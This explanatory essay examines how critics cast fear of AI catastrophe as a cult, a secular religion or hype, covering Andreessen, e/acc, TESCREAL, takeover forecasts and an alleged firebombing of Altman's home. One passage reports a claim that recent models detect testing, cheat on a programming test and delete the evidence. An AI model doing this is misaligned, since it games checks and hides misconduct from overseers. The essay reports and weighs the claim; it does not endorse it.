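# How critics portray public fear of AI catastrophe as a cult or as hype

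## Who is called an AI doomer, and how did the word become an insult?

"AI doomer" is a label, usually a hostile one, for someone who thinks artificial intelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe, especially human extinction. The word spread in the AI debate from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several well-known researchers began to warn openly of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Two groups that otherwise agree on little criticized these warnings. AI enthusiasts call the people who give them an apocalypse cult. Critics of the technology industry call the fear a secular religion, or free advertising for AI companies.

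Critics are attacking AI safety advocates, who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, whether or not they show fear in public. Their main worry is loss of control. Developers can train a system to score well on the tasks they set, but they cannot yet confirm that it is pursuing the goals they intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made this point at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He said that intelligence and "wanting what we want" are two different things, and he likened human control of a far more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The advocates include people who want all large-scale AI training to stop and safety researchers at the companies that do it.

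Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. They think the danger is delay, which would postpone cures, prevent economic growth and give China the lead. The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this view in a 2023 essay that likened the safety movement to an apocalypse cult. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, holds similar views. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

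AI ethics critics prioritise present harms such as bias, labour exploitation and concentrated power. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They worry about what companies already do with unreliable systems to people who often have no say. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those companies and toward an imaginary machine. Gebru and Torres go further and trace both the fear of AI and the enthusiasm for it to one bundle of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL.

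### What visible fear looks like

The most notorious example is an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, had been warning about superhuman AI for some twenty years. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which he thought was far too little. If development went ahead, he wrote, "everyone will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use for training, and a record of all sales of GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

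His critics most often quote his lines on enforcement. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of GPUs, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He did not ask for a strike on any existing facility, for the use of nuclear weapons, or for violence by private citizens. But his proposal would allow force against a country that had never signed the agreement. Readers who shared his worry immediately disagreed about it. Some thought he was only being frank about what it means to treat AI like nuclear proliferation, and pointed to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which did not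 start a war. Others called the plan insane, or expected it to discredit the whole field.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a much more restrained text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in part that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or policy. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a short preamble, the organisers said they kept the statement brief because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because they wanted signatories to see how many others shared their concern.

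On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and leaving the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for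 aligning superintelligence.

Coxon drew wide attention despite his junior position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted 142 million views on X and described him as a low-level employee who had been in his job for four months and in the field for three years, including time at OpenAI. Members of Congress from both parties responded. Republican senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Coxon anticipated one charge against him by denying that such fears were a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

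Paul Christiano, a more senior figure, helped create the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers while at OpenAI. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. He began with the point he considered most important, that the world faces "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes what he meant by a takeover: AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. For the next year alone, he put them at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

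A takeover in this sense need not mean extinction. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the change or soon after, and he counted the loss of human self-government as a disaster even if everybody lived. Wells's own subtitle, that AI will probably kill "most of us", is a stronger claim. Anyone summarizing what doomers believe has to choose between claims of quite different strength: near-certain death for all unless the work stops (Yudkowsky), a one in ten or greater chance of extinction (Hubinger), even odds of losing control (Christiano), and a one-line statement with no odds.

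### The word before AI

A doom was originally a law or a judgment, and a doomer was a person who handed one down. Merriam-Webster marks that sense as archaic and gives a second, "a prognosticator of doom". In the late sixteenth century, the playwright Robert Greene addressed Ate, the Greek goddess of ruin, as "doomer of bad-boding fates".

The modern use of "doomer" developed on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would begin to fall. In February 2005 a member of one such forum sorted its leading contributors into optimists, moderates and doomers, who thought it was "all over for the human race". He did it for fun, and some members took the name for themselves; one started a thread that August called "Being a happy doomer". But the word was also an insult almost from the start. In March 2005 another member refused to let an author call himself a doomer,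 arguing that nobody who thought all effort futile would work so hard. By September of that year someone had defined doomers on Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, as having a "faith based belief" in human helplessness, and had accused them of group-think. These claims make up most of the charge that AI doomers are a cult, which critics began making about eighteen years later.

In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon man in his twenties who wore dark clothes, smoked and had given up on life. A year later, in debates about climate change, commentators applied the word to the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who had argued in The New Yorker that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe. By 2020, some people called themselves climate doomers. Climate scientists such as Michael Mann attacked this outlook on the grounds that people who believe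 nothing can help will not act.

When fear of AI became a public matter in 2023, critics could use "doomer", a word that was already derogatory. Some of the people they applied it to had long talked about "doom" themselves. Members of the rationalist community, an online circle around Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, used "P(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and the expression reached the press after the release of GPT-4. This made "doomer" an easy name for people who forecast catastrophe. By 2024 the name had entered legislative politics. Merriam-Webster's slang entry for *doomer*, last updated in July 2025, quotes the technology site Ars Technica on a California bill to regulate AI, whose prominent backers "critics labeled as 'AI doomers'". The entry gives examples but no counts, so it is evidence that the usage spread but not of how fast. It would take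 an experiment to determine whether the label makes listeners trust a warning less.

### Who uses it, and against whom

The investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, used "doomers" specifically for people who fear that superintelligent AI may destroy humanity in *Superagency*, a book he published with Greg Beato in January 2025. He used "gloomers" for people who dislike AI because of job losses, disinformation and bias, and who also criticize the doomers, a description that fairly fits the AI ethics critics. When David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, he meant specifically the prediction that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave every rival behind.

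Other speakers use the word much more loosely. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with "a doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He was speaking in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative*, an episode of the podcast No Priors from 8 January 2026. He named none of these people in the remarks that TechSpot quoted, and he acknowledged that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

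Reporters who covered the interview disagreed about whom Huang meant. TechSpot took his target to be AI sceptics, haters and doom-mongers in general. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* said he was criticising "influencers who paint AI in a negative way". Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* took the doomers to be mainly people who warn that AI could put much of the workforce out of a job. Huang's own phrase, "end of the world", fits extinction better than unemployment. But on the broader readings, Gebru and Bender are doomers too, because they paint AI in a negative way, even though they reject the idea that it will kill everyone. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna use "doomers" for the people who do believe it.

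After Coxon resigned, officials in Washington used other words. Sacks told a television interviewer, "I think this is becoming a panic," referring to the fear that AI could harm people (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In mid-September, President Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). The headline of an Axios story used the phrase "war on AI doomers" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Axios chose the word "doomers" itself, in a news story rather than an opinion column, so for some journalists it is now an ordinary noun for one side of the argument.

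### Forecast and diagnosis

A few people gladly call themselves doomers, including Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of catastrophe for years, but he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that being called a doomer makes him very angry. In a January 2026 essay, he used "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and he advised against both. Many in the field prefer plain descriptions such as "AI safety". Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz find that phrase too vague and have used the deliberately clumsy "AI notkilleveryoneism".

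Amodei can reject the word "doomer" and still warn of catastrophe because the word both describes a belief and criticizes the person who holds it. It describes someone who expects a catastrophe, or thinks one likely enough to act on, and it implies that this person is irrational, fatalistic or in the grip of a faith. According to Merriam-Webster, which includes both senses, a doomer is "extremely pessimistic", often to the point of believing that nothing can be done, and people tend to apply the word to someone who has given up or is "overly pessimistic". Extreme pessimism is a matter of what someone believes, but nobody can judge it excessive without first working out how large the danger is.

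These four cases fit poorly with the charge of fatalism that Mann made against climate doomers, because all of them involved taking action or calling for it. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty, though its terms were alarming. The 2023 signatories asked governments to make the risk a priority. Coxon gave up his job in protest, and Christiano told his audience that a takeover is something "we should be working incredibly hard to avoid".

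The word "doomer" lets a speaker say both that a person expects something terrible and that the person is unreasonable to expect it. The first claim is plainly true, so listeners accept it, and they accept the second along with it without hearing an argument. If the target answers "I am not a doomer", he seems to take back the forecast, but if he accepts the name, he seems to admit that he is unreasonable. Asking about the two claims separately avoids this problem. The first question is what probability the person gives, of what event and by when, and the second is what is wrong with the reasoning behind it.

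## Is fear of AI a cult, as Marc Andreessen and the accelerationists say?

A week after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that a machine has no goals because it is not alive, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is "a profound category error". He added that nobody can test the idea. Since he thought neither logic nor evidence supported it, he looked for other reasons why people hold it so fiercely. He suggested self-importance, money and membership in an apocalypse cult, and he returned to the cult explanation in 2026.

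The claim that fear of AI is a cult comes last in this argument because it depends on the two earlier steps. People look for a psychological explanation of a belief when they cannot find an ordinary one. Seismologists' worry about earthquakes, for example, needs no psychological explanation.

### "It's not alive"

Andreessen begins his argument with evolution. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of selection shaped them that way, he argues, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He wrote that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The argument has some merit, because a language model did not acquire its habits by competing to survive, and it would be a mistake to assume that it must resent people or crave power as a tyrant does.

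But safety advocates mostly fear a system with unintended goals, and a system can have goals without being alive. To have a goal in this sense, it only has to choose actions that lead to some result, as a chess program does. A disaster can also happen without any goal behind it. People designed, built, owned and ran the reactor at Chernobyl, and it exploded without any of them wanting it to.

The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, says it describes AI in two incompatible ways. Early on, Andreessen says every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love". A few pages later, he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs called this a bait and switch, though he himself sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. If "compassionate" is shorthand for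 how a machine behaves, "goal" can be too, and the risk then depends on what machines do, whether or not they want anything.

By 2026 there was more model behaviour to examine. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky described it as an observed phenomenon that the latest models usually detect when someone is testing them and may hide misconduct. His example is a model that writes code to cheat on a programming test and then removes the evidence. Yudkowsky is a party to the dispute and cites no study at that point, and such an episode reveals nothing about inner desires. Still, "it doesn't have goals" is a poor description of a program that behaves this way.

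Andreessen himself discussed coding agents and self-improvement on a podcast that his firm posted that April as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). A coding agent is a model that chooses its own steps toward an objective somebody gives it. Customers pay for what Andreessen's 2023 argument ruled out. This doesn't show that such a system would kill anybody, but it means that critics have to examine how these systems behave and cannot dismiss the danger by definition.

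### "What would falsify the hypothesis?"

Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what would prove the doomers wrong and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Yudkowsky's central forecast is that superhuman AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The forecast has no date, so years without a catastrophe don't count against it, and if it came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it.

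Other forecasts are easier to check. Paul Christiano's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year has a deadline. A year without a takeover would not refute it, but statisticians can score a long run of such forecasts, as they do with chances of rain. Some steps in the argument can also be checked by observation. Yudkowsky points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. He writes that in 2024 people would have dismissed as fantasy the claim that an AI could do enough damage to take down the American power grid. Mythos is evidence that capabilities grew quickly, but not that a capable model would turn on people, which is the part Andreessen doubts most.

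Andreessen's own alternative is no easier to test. He argues that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and he cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about technologies such as radio and cars. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Because the archive collects false alarms, it can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false. Andreessen partly concedes the point by allowing that a panic may inflate "a legitimate concern".

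### The bracketed definition

To show that the fear is a cult, Andreessen copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of the world is near and that a devoted group will bring it about or survive it. He inserted his own terms in square brackets and called the pattern "so obvious" that he was surprised more people did not see it, but the definition fits much less well than he suggests.

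| Clause of the definition | Andreessen's insertion | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A "coming fundamental transformation of society" | "the arrival of AI" | Well, but it fits Andreessen too, who calls AI quite possibly the most important thing civilization has created. |
| "All things will be changed" | "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world" | It can hardly miss, because the insertion covers almost any large outcome. |
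| "Only dramatic events" can "change the world" | Bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes, which would "prevent AI" | Backwards. A ban is meant to stop the transformation. |
| "The devout and dedicated" bring about the change or survive it | None | Badly. Yudkowsky expects believers to die with everyone else, and wants governments to act. |
| A "new, purified world" follows | "AI bans" | Badly. Bans have already served as the dramatic event. |
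| The faithful receive a reward | Failing that, people admit that the doomers were right | Weakly. Most people who make a forecast would like that. |

The clause about the devout is the most important part of the definition, because it separates a millenarian sect from a group of people who expect something bad. Andreessen inserted nothing for that clause. "AI bans" is also an odd choice for paradise, since a world with a ban would look much like the present one except for inspectors in the data centres.

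In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan says many safety advocates think AI could either kill everyone or let people live as "immortal superbeings without material scarcity". The second outcome is far closer to a paradise or purified world, and Émile Torres bases a different religious charge on it. Andreessen could hardly use it against the doomers, because in his own essay he promises cures for all diseases and travel between the stars.

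Even if every clause had fitted, that would only describe how a group of people talk and what they hope for. It would leave open whether advanced AI is dangerous. Jacobs similarly complained that Andreessen had promised to judge the arguments "on their merits" and then answered the question of whether AI will kill everyone with name-calling.

### The accelerationists' own creed

E/acc is the movement that most eagerly took Andreessen's side. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account, dates its launch to May 2022, when a Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die!*, he had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before he founded Extropic, a computing startup, and he began e/acc as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer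 movements".

The accelerationist doctrine begins with thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos borrows the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and that life arose this way. The doctrine holds that growth, driven by technology and markets, continues the same process. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

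Religion News Service reports that Verdon and other accelerationists regard a failure to accelerate as the true existential threat. On this view, life persists by expanding, so a civilization that holds back its most powerful technology puts itself at risk. Another argument, which doesn't rely on physics, is that people die when cures are postponed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, notes that some accelerationists go on to call anyone who slows AI down a murderer.

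The argument that a pause would mean lost cures is serious, and anyone who wants a pause has to answer it. The argument from physics is much weaker. A process isn't good just because matter tends towards it, since a tumour also draws energy from its surroundings and expands. And if nothing can stop the process, doomers can't stop it either, so it is hard to see why anybody should fear them.

An early e/acc website stated that the movement had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure" and promised to "preserve the light of technocapital". People who fear AI catastrophe could cite this as an admission, because it suggests that at least some of the movement's founders did not think a future without humans would be a disaster. That is a very different reply from saying that such a future will not happen.

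Supporters and critics have also described e/acc in religious terms, much as Andreessen describes his opponents. Verdon joked about the resemblance, and at various times called e/acc "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult". Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe", and it closes with a list of "Patron Saints" that includes Beff Jezos. Fortune (2023) reported that some readers on social media called it "culty". World of Weird Things' *marc andreessen's i have a demand speech* cast technology as a god and Andreessen as "its high priest". Fortune (2023) also reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" a month after the manifesto, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

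E/acc fits Wikipedia's definition better than the doomers do. Its members expect a total transformation, want it to come, and invite a dedicated group to bring it about. Andreessen is a less clear case. Brennan thinks he expects AI to be "transformative the same way the internet was", and on the a16z podcast Andreessen argued that both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people are slow to adapt. Someone can also write like a preacher and still be right about medicine, a defence that applies both to accelerationists and to the people they call a cult.

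### Life in the Bay Area scene

Andreessen wrote that AI risk had developed "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", and that everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area could see it. He did not list the behaviours, but he linked to a former insider's account of life at and around MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute.

Most scholars of religion say "new religious movement" instead of "cult", because calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has studied it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton kept the word for groups in which followers come to worship a charismatic leader, coercive pressure reshapes how members think, and the people at the top exploit them. By that standard, sharing an unusual belief about the future and talking about little else is not enough to make a group of friends a cult.

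The rationalist community has some features of a cult. Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong, and few online movements owe so much to one writer. Brennan, who lives among rationalists and has friends at Anthropic, is used to hearing people talk about the apocalypse and calls this "a very, very weird social environment". The most serious case is that of the Zizians, as the press calls them, a small breakaway group that American investigators have linked to several killings between 2022 and 2025. Its members had fallen out with the main rationalist organisations years before. If the investigators are right, the community has produced at least one dangerous sect.

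Coercion and obedience are harder to find in the community at large. Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct", because some work for AI companies and others want those companies to stop. A group under one leader's control would not normally tolerate that disagreement or publish complaints from former insiders, but the account of MIRI that Andreessen linked to is on LessWrong.

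The charge is also hard to apply to people outside the scene, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose knowledge of neural networks did not come from a forum. Andreessen acknowledges that "actual industry experts" share the fear, but he says that the cult has "pulled in" these people. On that reading, any expert who agrees with the doomers is another recruit, so no amount of expert agreement could count against the theory. Andreessen objects to this kind of reasoning a few paragraphs earlier.

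### The attack on Sam Altman's home

His essay did contain one prediction that events could bear out. Cults, he wrote, have a hard time staying clear of "violence and death".

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had come to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and was carrying kerosene and a document entitled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The document also referred to humanity's "impending extinction", according to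 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

He faces two federal charges and, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

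The prosecution and defence disagree about his state of mind. In April the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he "understood what he believed his mission to be". His public defender says he was in acute psychosis. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), though the defence was not seeking it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Such a hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so the allegations were still unproven at that stage.

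On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told doomers to look at "what they have helped incite". *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, went further and attributed one suspect's actions to a whole movement, writing that "the AI doomers" had begun to attack technology companies.

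The suspect did have links to people who fear AI. Religion News Service reports that in a podcast interview in January he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, said he had no role in it but had posted about 34 messages on its Discord server over about two years. Fortune (2026) reports that none contained an explicit call to violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". The movement's ideas had reached him, but the public evidence cannot settle whether they caused the attack or whether a man in a mental crisis seized on them.

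Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that Altman should fear no "fire in the night". He also answered an old taunt, that anyone who truly expected extinction would turn to violence, by arguing that violence would not work. If one executive died, another would take the job, and if one company closed, others would buy its chips, so he argued that only a law binding every country can stop the technology. He compared the taunt to asking how sure a parent must be that a child has cancer before killing puppies, which would not cure the cancer however sure the parent was.

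That answers well the charge that Yudkowsky's beliefs logically require terrorism. It is less likely to dissuade a reader who accepts his forecast but ignores his strategy, or who thinks that frightening a few executives would gain time. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders must tell their followers to stay peaceful, but he argues that no movement can guarantee success "given base rates of mental illness in the population". Some of his allies want the movement to do more. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it right to blame the safety community, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Mowshowitz urged doomers to stop calling AI developers murderers, even if they believe it.

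One attacker is weak evidence about a movement. Thousands of people have feared extinction from AI for years, so if that fear routinely made people violent, we would expect many attacks by now. We would also expect the leaders of a violent cult to approve, but nearly all prominent safety advocates denounced this attack. In 2025, one of them had phoned AI companies to warn their security staff about a former protest leader who had disappeared after hinting at violence. Some of the encouragement to violence came from the movement's opponents. Mowshowitz collected posts in which they mocked doomers as cowards for not attacking anyone, and in one of these the writer asked a campaigner, "why don't you go bomb a data center?"

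People can also be angry about AI without fearing a catastrophe. Days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Residents tend to oppose data centres because of power bills and noise.

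Andreessen's claim of legal responsibility is the weakest part of his post. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, American governments may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An essay that asks for a treaty falls far short of that standard. His claim of moral responsibility is harder to dismiss, but it would also apply to the industry's leaders, who have themselves warned of mass destruction. In his blog post about the attack, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

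## Do doomers and accelerationists share one secular religion, as Gebru and Torres say?

Andreessen called people who fear AI a cult, and some of his own allies have described accelerationism as a religion. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that doomers and accelerationists share the same religion. They say both camps hope for the same posthuman paradise, expect a superhuman machine to bring it about, and disagree mainly about whether the machine will kill everyone first. They call this shared worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies.

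The two began working together in late 2022, when Gebru suggested a paper on eugenic thinking in the AI field. Torres had been a longtermist for years before deciding that the movement was dangerous, and knew the people concerned. In their drafts, they kept having to explain that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, wrote about the singularity and helped to found longtermism, so Torres coined an acronym to save space. Torres (2023) explained it to a general audience that June in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in the magazine Truthdig. Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024.

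| Ideology | Main idea | People Torres connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s, prized perpetual progress and self-transformation. | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, will soon change the world faster than people can comprehend. | Ray Kurzweil |
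| Cosmism | Humans should merge with technology, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better and to hold more accurate beliefs. | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. | Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead |

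### Descent from eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by controlling heredity. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres divide it into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they admired to have more children and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. The second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people's traits directly, within a single generation.

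Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres argue that the attitudes of the first eugenicists survived along with transhumanism. They point to a preoccupation with IQ and to approving references to Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian mailing list. Bostrom apologised, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw the email's claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom had also listed higher birth rates among less intelligent people as a possible existential risk.

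Transhumanists answer that the old eugenicists used coercion, whereas they would leave the choice to individuals. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres predicted that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice, though nobody has yet tried such a policy on a large scale.

The personal and financial ties are easier to document. Torres recounts in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped the AI company DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term AGI to him. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two institutes that study existential risk. Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars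 from backers close to effective altruism, above all Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in a fraud. These ties are good evidence that some of the people most worried about superhuman AI also helped start the race to build it.

### Systems with a defined job

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI rather than try to build it more carefully, and to "work on defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols."

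Engineers building software to find tumours in chest scans know what images it will receive and what counts as a mistake, so they can test it on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. By contrast, OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can write a list of tests that covers so much work. Gebru and Torres conclude that a system without a defined scope is unsafe, however good its makers' intentions are.

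Developers can reply that they test general models for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking. But such tests cannot rule out dangers that nobody thought to test for, so the reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. The objection would also apply equally if AGI had no historical connection to eugenics. Many doomers would welcome the advice that follows from it. Yudkowsky also wants developers to stop building ever more general systems, although he fears what such a system would do if it worked, while Gebru and Torres are mostly concerned with the harm done by systems that don't work as advertised.

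### God, demon and paradise

Torres thinks that transhumanism began as a substitute for faith. In the Truthdig article, they wrote that twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had provided, so they "invented a new, secular religion". Several of its parts resemble Christianity:

- God is AGI, which believers expect to know everything, do almost anything and solve humanity's problems. If it turns against people, it is a demon, and Elon Musk did once say that with AI "we are summoning the demon".
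- Eternal life comes from biological enhancement or from copying a mind into a computer. People who die too early can hope for resurrection, because companies will freeze their bodies or preserve their brains. Torres reports that Bostrom is a customer of one such company and that Sam Altman signed up with another.
- Paradise is a civilisation of trillions of happy digital people spread among the stars.
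- The last judgment is the arrival of superhuman AI, which leads either to paradise or to doom. An essay from the Social Science Research Council finds a similar pattern in older AI stories, where a period of upheaval comes before "a transformative new Eden".

Believers also have a mission. Torres quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former colleague of Yudkowsky's, who wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers must save the world.

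The comparison works well for immortality and paradise, which leading figures openly promise, but badly for the last judgment. In Christianity, God separates the righteous from the wicked, whereas Yudkowsky expects a badly built AI to kill both, and whether it does so depends on engineering.

Torres told Gebru that doomers and accelerationists differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AGI will kill everybody. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Andreessen seemed to accept the TESCREAL label. In 2023 his Twitter profile called him an AI accelerationist and read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He later removed "TESCREAList", and Torres suggests this was probably because he realised that it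 was not a compliment. He may have been joking, so the profile is weak evidence of what he believes.

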